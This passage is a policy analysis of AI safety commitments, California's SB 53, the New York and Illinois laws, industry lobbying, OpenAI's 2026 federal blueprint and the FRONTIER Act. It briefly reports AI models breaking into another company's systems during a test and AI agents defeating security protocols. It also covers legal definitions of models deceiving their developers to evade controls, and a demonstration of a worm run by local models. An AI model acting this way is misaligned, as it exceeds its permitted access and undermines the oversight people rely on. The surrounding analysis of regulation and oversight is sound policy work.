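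The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. Eight companies made no audio or images and automatically received all four points for labelling such content. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for outside testing by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, although the commitment called for outside testing of every major release within its scope. Without the default points for content labels and for Palantir's model weights, the average falls to about 50 percent. It falls to 49 percent if each commitment counts equally, regardless of how many indicators it has. Roughly half is therefore a fair summary of what companies disclosed, but it may be a very inaccurate measure of what they did.

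The effect of the commitments is even harder to determine. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019, and Meta's two points for work on society's greatest challenges rest on sources from 2022, so both companies had evidently begun this work before they made the commitments. To measure the effect, the researchers would have needed scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed, and they had neither.

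### The 2024 Seoul commitments

The next large set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was easier to check. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024 that 16 organisations had agreed to them. Nine of these had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China.

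Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their thresholds. They chose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could withhold sensitive commercial information from the public.

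Ten of the 16 companies have published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, have also published frameworks, bringing the total to 12 of 20. METR's undated tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the other eight. It lists no framework from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, or the later signers 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

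Some of the published frameworks omit things the companies promised. METR found that only six of the original 16 signers had frameworks with capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release and conditions for halting development: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their promises, graded the signers just after the deadline. It gave six of them an F and none higher than a B-. It also found that ten, including Meta, had not met every part of the commitment.

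A company can also publish a framework without being especially safe. xAI published one but received a failing grade in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Mistral, which had not published a framework by METR's count, came last. Anthropic came first, as it had in the Midas Project's grades. These grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, but different reviewers using different methods keep putting Anthropic at or near the top.

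### Are voluntary commitments worth having?

Supporters say voluntary commitments are quick, let companies try different methods, and give lawmakers something to build on. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the White House commitments "a valuable first step" in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but said binding rules had to follow.

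The first seven companies signed the commitments about two months after Altman's Senate testimony. The commitments outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded. The companies were slower to carry them out. By the end of 2024, 17 months after signing, their average score was 69 percent.

Critics object that the commitments are vague and that nobody enforces them. The scores support the complaint about vagueness. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues did not subtract anything for the encryption because the commitment offered no way to weigh its harm against the benefit of the partnerships. They recommend that future commitments define success, fit each company's role, and require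 regular public reports.

The effect of having no penalties is harder to assess. Neither OpenAI nor Apple faced any, yet OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent, so something other than punishment must have moved the companies that did well. They may have cared about their reputation, wanted to reassure customers or believed in the work. These motives seem strong at a few frontier developers and much weaker elsewhere, which is a problem if any developer can produce a dangerous model. Governments have also done little in public about missed promises. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a British minister, answered a parliamentary question about how the government would help ensure that the Seoul signers kept theirs. She replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute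 was discussing the frameworks with developers.

There is better evidence that governments learned from the first attempt. The Seoul commitments specified a document and a deadline, so anyone could check whether a company had delivered. The deadline probably helped. METR's first review, in August 2024, examined three frameworks, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve. In December 2025 it still counted twelve, so the companies that had missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up. By then California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to have such a framework.

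## State transparency laws and the companies' lobbying over them

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks, which had been voluntary commitments, a legal requirement. It took effect in January 2026, about six months after Anthropic published a similar proposal. New York and Illinois also passed similar laws. Some companies that now support these laws had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill.

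### Anthropic's transparency proposal

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out rules that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt as an interim step. Anthropic argued that safety standards might take years to agree on, and that test methods go out of date within months, so a government should not fix them in law.

Only the largest developers would have to comply. Anthropic suggested two possible cut-offs, about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each of these developers would publish a "secure development framework", Anthropic's term for a safety framework. It would explain how the company reduces the risk that a model helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or acts on its own in harmful ways its developer did not intend. The company would also certify that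 it was following the framework and publish a system card with each new model.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists further terms. A developer could redact trade secrets and details that might endanger the public, but would have to briefly justify each redaction. It would also have to name a corporate officer responsible for the framework and keep each version for at least five years. Attorneys general could seek civil penalties for intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, but the developer would first have 30 days to correct the violation.

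The ban on false statements is the strongest part of the proposal. Existing laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, so making it illegal to lie about the framework would also protect employees who expose such a lie. But a company can hardly break the ban if its framework is too vague for a prosecutor to check, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them.

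Anthropic acknowledged that it and its main rivals already did most of what its proposal required, so the proposal would have placed little new burden on Anthropic. It wanted a law so that companies, itself included, could not withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful.

### What SB 53 requires

On July 9, 2025, two days after Anthropic's announcement, State Senator Scott Wiener added similar duties to SB 53, which until then had covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener credited the expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned, and three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, according to the California State Assembly. Anthropic was therefore probably not the main source of the new duties. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

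The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contains these main provisions:

- **Coverage.** A developer is covered once it has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Those that also pass the $500 million revenue test, which includes their affiliates' revenue, are large developers.
- **Catastrophic risk.** This is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.
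- **Framework.** Large developers must publish one, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models.
- **Incidents.** Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.
- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.
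- **Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for false statements about its framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which a company can count as a large developer. It is a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. A single fine would not deter them, but bad publicity or fines for a long series of violations might.

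The bill lost several provisions before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold, both to meet opponents' concerns. An earlier version also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only advises the legislature on the law's scope, starting in 2027. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

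SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic's proposal in requiring incident reports to the government, which Anthropic had not listed among its core requirements. But the law's revenue threshold is five times the one Anthropic had suggested, which makes it looser on that point.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in June. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

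Illinois's SB 315 adds the yearly outside audits that California dropped. This makes the Illinois law the strictest of the three on verification.

### The first year of SB 53

Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it and called for a federal standard with similar rules.

The first prominent complaint came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul frameworks, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied, because the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows how much such a law depends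 on how a company words its own rules. Only the attorney general can take such a case to court.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well incident reporting works, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law and the first official summary is due in 2027. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights or loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

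*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that OpenAI ran a security evaluation in the summer of 2026 without enough safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then found similar cases that nobody had noticed or disclosed. Anthropic reported three of its own on July 30. SB 53 probably does not require a report when a model breaks into a real company during a test but injures nobody and does not deceive its developer.

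In August, OpenAI asked that California's SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This is better evidence of support than praise for a law already in force, since OpenAI would have to obey the new rules. But OpenAI made the request after its own models had caused a scandal, when stricter rules were likely anyway.

Newsom responded in September with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that defeated security protocols and people who apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

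The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and use and report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, calls a kill switch. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. These proposals would replace much of SB 53's reliance on company-written rules, but they need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

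Few people are qualified to run such a system. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues urge California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Since working on their study, one of them has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

### Which models the compute threshold misses

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that cast doubt on the law's coverage. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is mainly about how to measure AI progress, but in it he also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

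Whether those models fall outside SB 53 depends on which kinds of training the law and Anthropic each count. The law's count includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and fine-tuning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figure also includes reinforcement learning. The two counts therefore appear to match, and most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law.

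Anthropic is still covered as a company if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that Kaplan's statement does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, exceeded it. If they did, Anthropic would need a framework and whistleblower protections. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold or report a critical incident that such a model caused. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but they remain voluntary for these models, a situation its 2025 proposal was meant to end.

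The gap will probably widen as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, following Nesov's guesses, that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. A developer could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, and the law wouldn't cover it because it applies only above that number.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks objects that this is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. SB 53 already addresses part of this objection, because its revenue test limits most of its duties to large companies. Lowering the compute threshold while keeping the revenue test would cover more of Anthropic's models without adding much work for start-ups.

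It would not help with dangerous models from small developers or open models that anyone can run. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads between machines) and adapt its strategy as it spreads. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

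### What the companies said about SB 1047 and SB 53

Newsom criticised compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposed much lighter duties.

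SB 1047, also by Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down, and the attorney general could have sued them if they failed. An early version would also have created a state Frontier Model Division to oversee risk assessments. The California State Assembly lists the business associations California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents.

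OpenAI opposed SB 1047 too, 15 months after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing system. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the risks it covered. Wiener answered that leaving would not exempt a company, since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, but Congress was not close to passing any, so in practice the company was arguing for no binding rules at that time. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

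Anthropic took a middle position. It first asked legislators to remove the Frontier Model Division and to limit the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, which weakened the bill. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. The letter helped the bill's supporters.

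The companies divided again over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington acted. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European commitments. After Newsom signed the bill, both OpenAI and Meta welcomed it.

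By June 2026, OpenAI supported the California, New York and Illinois laws as a basis for a federal one, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) explains that matching state laws reduce fragmentation, and it supports preempting state laws on the same risks once Congress has passed a comprehensive framework. OpenAI's position has changed since 2024, but the laws it came to support are also much weaker than the bill it opposed.

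### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules in exchange and would probably have made SB 53 unenforceable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, calling it too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite position that March, when it asked the White House in a submission for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It argued that differing state rules would slow American companies competing with China. A company that operates nationally has a fair complaint about inconsistent rules, but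 the public could not have enforced voluntary cooperation.

### Election spending

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour a single national AI policy and argues that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

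Brockman, one of OpenAI's most senior leaders, gave the money personally, so the donation does not establish the company's position. However, it helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI later supported. Meta set up political committees in 2025, including one for California elections, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said that AI companies have a responsibility to help make the technology serve the public, and that well-funded groups were working against such safeguards. Its donation was about a fifth of Leading the Future's initial commitments. Anthropic already largely followed the transparency rules it was spending to support, so its commercial interests aligned with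 its stated principles.

Bores and the other lead sponsors of the three state laws have since asked for more than their laws require. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the laboratories to agree among themselves to slow development, with outside verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

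## OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for combining the three state laws into a single national one and adding government testing of the most capable models before release. By September the company was urging Congress to act within months. It also supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create a rather different system.

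### What OpenAI proposed

The law would cover only severe risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to:

- test their models for these dangers, add safeguards, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable;
- publish a safety framework and transparency reports, with redactions to protect security and trade secrets;
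- hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow the framework;
- report critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and their own staff;
- refrain from punishing employees who report severe risks or breaches of the law.

Most of these duties come from the state laws, and the yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. OpenAI also wanted "enforceable consequences" for companies that break the rules. It opposed "blanket safe harbors", so a company could not escape all liability for severe harm just by following the required procedures. It proposed no fines and did not specify what a victim would have to prove in court.

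The blueprint's duty to report incidents applied only to deployed models. Later that summer, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. Under the June wording, OpenAI might not have had to report this.

Once the federal law was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. States could still regulate other matters, such as the protection of young people and the electricity use of data centres.

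Much of the blueprint is about strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Congress would make it permanent, give it more money and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet official, and its staff would have access to classified computers. CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine the leading developers periodically. These assessments would include the developers' progress towards recursive self-improvement and the powerful models they use only internally, which a test before public release would miss.

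### A required test without a veto

Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by CAISI before public release. It would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not propose how long CAISI should have.

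Suppose the limit is 30 days, each evaluation takes a team 20 days, and CAISI has two teams. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two evaluations by day 20, two more by day 40, and the last on day 60. Under OpenAI's rule, three of the five models could go on sale on day 30 without a completed evaluation. Under a licensing system, every model would need a result first, so the last would wait until day 60. Either rule works well if CAISI has enough staff. A staff shortage would expose the public to risk from unevaluated models under OpenAI's rule and make developers and their customers wait under licensing.

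In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Fatima Faisal Khan says the blueprint's main weakness is that the test would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests funding CAISI in line with its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. In the example above, ten extra days would reduce unevaluated releases from three to one.

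OpenAI argues against a veto because safety testing needs many sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants to keep releasing improved versions of a model frequently, which a slow approval process would prevent. Khan accepts the value of not having one government censor between a company and its customers. But she objects that publishing a warning does not stop a dangerous release, and that lawsuits do not undo a biological attack.

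Testing could still influence a company even if CAISI cannot block a release. If CAISI published a finding that a model helps novices make pathogens, a company that released the model anyway would risk its reputation and give future plaintiffs strong evidence. This pressure is probably enough for moderate risks, but it is much less reassuring for the catastrophic risks that the blueprint is supposed to address, especially if a developer believes that a competitor is about to release a similar model.

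### The executive order and Altman's request to Congress

President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing the day OpenAI published its blueprint. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final order instead asks companies to let the government review their models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly states that it does not authorize licensing or permit requirements.

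Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the order relies on classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) highlights that OpenAI instead preferred CAISI, a civilian scientific body. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks, but outsiders cannot check results that it keeps secret. OpenAI's plan would partly combine the two approaches, since security agencies would lend CAISI staff and data, and developers would publish CAISI's findings.

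*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, in Washington that week, asked lawmakers to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and to add government scientists expert in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged them to reject proposals for government approval before release, though he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier. The blueprint would make the evaluation compulsory and leave only the decision to release with the company, so Stanciuc is only partly right to interpret the visit as an attempt to keep the review process voluntary.

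Later that month, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models even though no licensing law existed. This weakens the case for leaving a veto out of the statute. If officials can already stop a model by other means, a law could protect developers as well as the public by specifying when officials may do so, for how long, and with what right of appeal.

### Missing methods and undefined terms

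Khan focused on what Congress would need to make the plan work, whereas most early commentary had discussed OpenAI's motives. Her main finding is that many of the duties depend on methods and institutions that do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and few qualified auditors. OpenAI acknowledges much of this, since it asks CAISI to develop the measurements and help create a market of assessors.

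CAISI would develop those measurements with the companies it evaluates, partly from data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, so companies could gain more influence through the benchmarks than through the law. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and make the final decision on their content.

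The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", although the duties to test models and protect whistleblowers both depend on it. An employee who reported a danger would not know whether the law protected them until a court defined the term. The blueprint leaves "critical safety incident" undefined too. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident they must report. A definition for AI incidents may come sooner, because California already has one that Congress could copy, though it is narrow.

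The proposed audits have two further weaknesses. The company would choose and pay its auditor, and the auditor would check only whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework was adequate. Khan asks why the government shouldn't do the audits itself when there are only about five frontier developers. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for an agency to handle. A government team might be faster to set up and would not depend on the companies for fees, though it would still have to compete with them for staff.

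Her most serious concern is the order of events. Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests. If Congress overrode state laws before the tests were ready, California could no longer enforce SB 53 and no working federal system would replace it. OpenAI partly addresses this by proposing preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But a framework could be in place on paper long before anyone can run the tests. Congress could solve the problem by delaying preemption until CAISI has published its methods and completed its first evaluations.

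Khan considers the requirement for transparency reports and the whistleblower protections nearly ready to enact, since existing laws offer models for both. Congress could pass these first and add the harder provisions later.

### The case for a narrow law

OpenAI wants the law to apply only to the most capable systems. It says rules for every developer would burden start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier, while a narrow law would let CAISI concentrate its few experts on the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. In his September post, Lehane adds that rules for frontier models should not become a way to restrict open models, most of which compete on cost, control and speed rather than on being the most capable.

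He also argues that regulation would make power less concentrated. The leading laboratories currently set most of their own safety rules, and public standards would give some of that authority to elected governments. This is a good argument for binding standards but a weaker one for the blueprint, which lets laboratories make the most important decision, whether to release a model.

Khan replies that OpenAI says it wants to protect small companies but hasn't designed a rule that would do so. The blueprint doesn't specify the threshold or who pays for evaluations. A start-up would avoid the costs while its models were weak, but would face them all at once when it began to compete with OpenAI. Lower fees for new entrants, or duties that increase in stages, would reduce that problem.

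The narrow scope also excludes fraud, discrimination, privacy and job losses. Khan calls this choice defensible because catastrophes have the highest stakes. Khan also calls it convenient for OpenAI, because the excluded harms lead to most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. A law on catastrophic risk does not have to solve every other problem, but it should leave states free to address them. The blueprint's phrase "the same frontier safety risks" is vague enough that companies might use it to challenge state laws on other subjects in court.

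### What OpenAI asked for in September

In July, OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) still presented the states' progress as groundwork for a national standard. In a more urgent post on September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and wrote that "Congress should act before it adjourns". He said OpenAI expected to support bills that materially raised safety standards, even if it would have written them differently.

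OpenAI now also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards worked. Developers would have to notify organisations whose systems a model had broken into during testing, which would fill the gap in the June proposal on incidents.

Lehane endorsed four California bills as well:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
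- AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards, which makes it harder for someone to turn an AI-designed pathogen into a real one.
- SB 1119 would regulate companion chatbots for children and teenagers.

OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills. Lehane said the company reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The timing makes the endorsements less impressive. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all four bills had already passed the legislature and that Governor Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI's support could hardly have affected those two, though it may have helped the others.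 Endorsing the bills also makes it harder for the company to oppose similar ones elsewhere.

A week later, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. OpenAI had proposed such audits in June, but now it supported them in a bill.

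### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing its preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it "net-negative as written". The sponsors then cut the draft down to its rules on frontier models. They introduced the result on July 23 with four colleagues, two from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

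The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table. The financial tests cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
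| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

An auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, assesses whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the assessment, which addresses one of Khan's objections to OpenAI's plan.

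A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would get companies to correct problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

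Each very large developer would then hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and computer systems. The verifier would examine models the company uses internally as well as those it sells. At least once every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. The report would list weaknesses, recommend corrections and disclose any limits on the verifier's access.

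Under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

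The bill therefore differs from OpenAI's blueprint on its central point. It doesn't require CAISI to evaluate each model before release, and it gives the government emergency power to stop a model. CBS News reported support only for parts of the bill, so Lehane's statement doesn't show that OpenAI had accepted the emergency power.

### Would private verifiers be strict enough?

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the July bill the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier AI. He argues that Congress should not write technical standards into law because they would soon become outdated, while competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators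 compete to meet them. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, makes a similar case.

Competition could also make verifiers lenient. King expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow or expensive, but thorough assessments often take more time and money. Developers choose their verifiers, so a verifier that finds many problems may lose customers.

The main counterweight is that the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has assessed fail to meet the required standard, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The rule is clever because it gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses instead of hiding them to please a client. It works less well for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could earn fees for years before anything went wrong, and revoking its licence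 afterwards would not help the victims.

The standard is also permissive. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In a simple expected-value calculation, a model expected to produce $50 billion in benefits would pass as long as its chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe was below 5 percent. Few people would accept a 4 percent chance of a disaster that large from one product. Verifiers could apply the standard more cautiously, but the definition does not clearly require them to.

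King points out two gaps in coverage. The first is that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion but have little revenue, and so never need a verifier. He would put a developer in the top tier if it passed either financial test. The second gap is that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. King warns that more efficient algorithms could bring leading models below the threshold. According to what Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed in December, some leading Claude models had already fallen below it. King proposes letting the threshold move in both directions and adding tests of what a model can do.

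The federal bill's incident rules are stronger than California's in some respects. The bill requires a loss of control to be reported even if nobody is hurt, although it does not define "loss of control." Both California and the bill set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but the bill counts each day as a separate violation, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million. However, the sponsors' summary includes no whistleblower protections, even though OpenAI had asked for them and employees are often the first to know about a problem.

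The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and companies would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one receiving its licence. Even if Congress had passed the bill in September 2026, as OpenAI wanted, this requirement might not have taken effect until the spring of 2028.

### The December revision

The July bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted. The clause was narrower than the earlier draft's ban, but it again raised Khan's concern about timing because the federal verifiers would not yet be operating.

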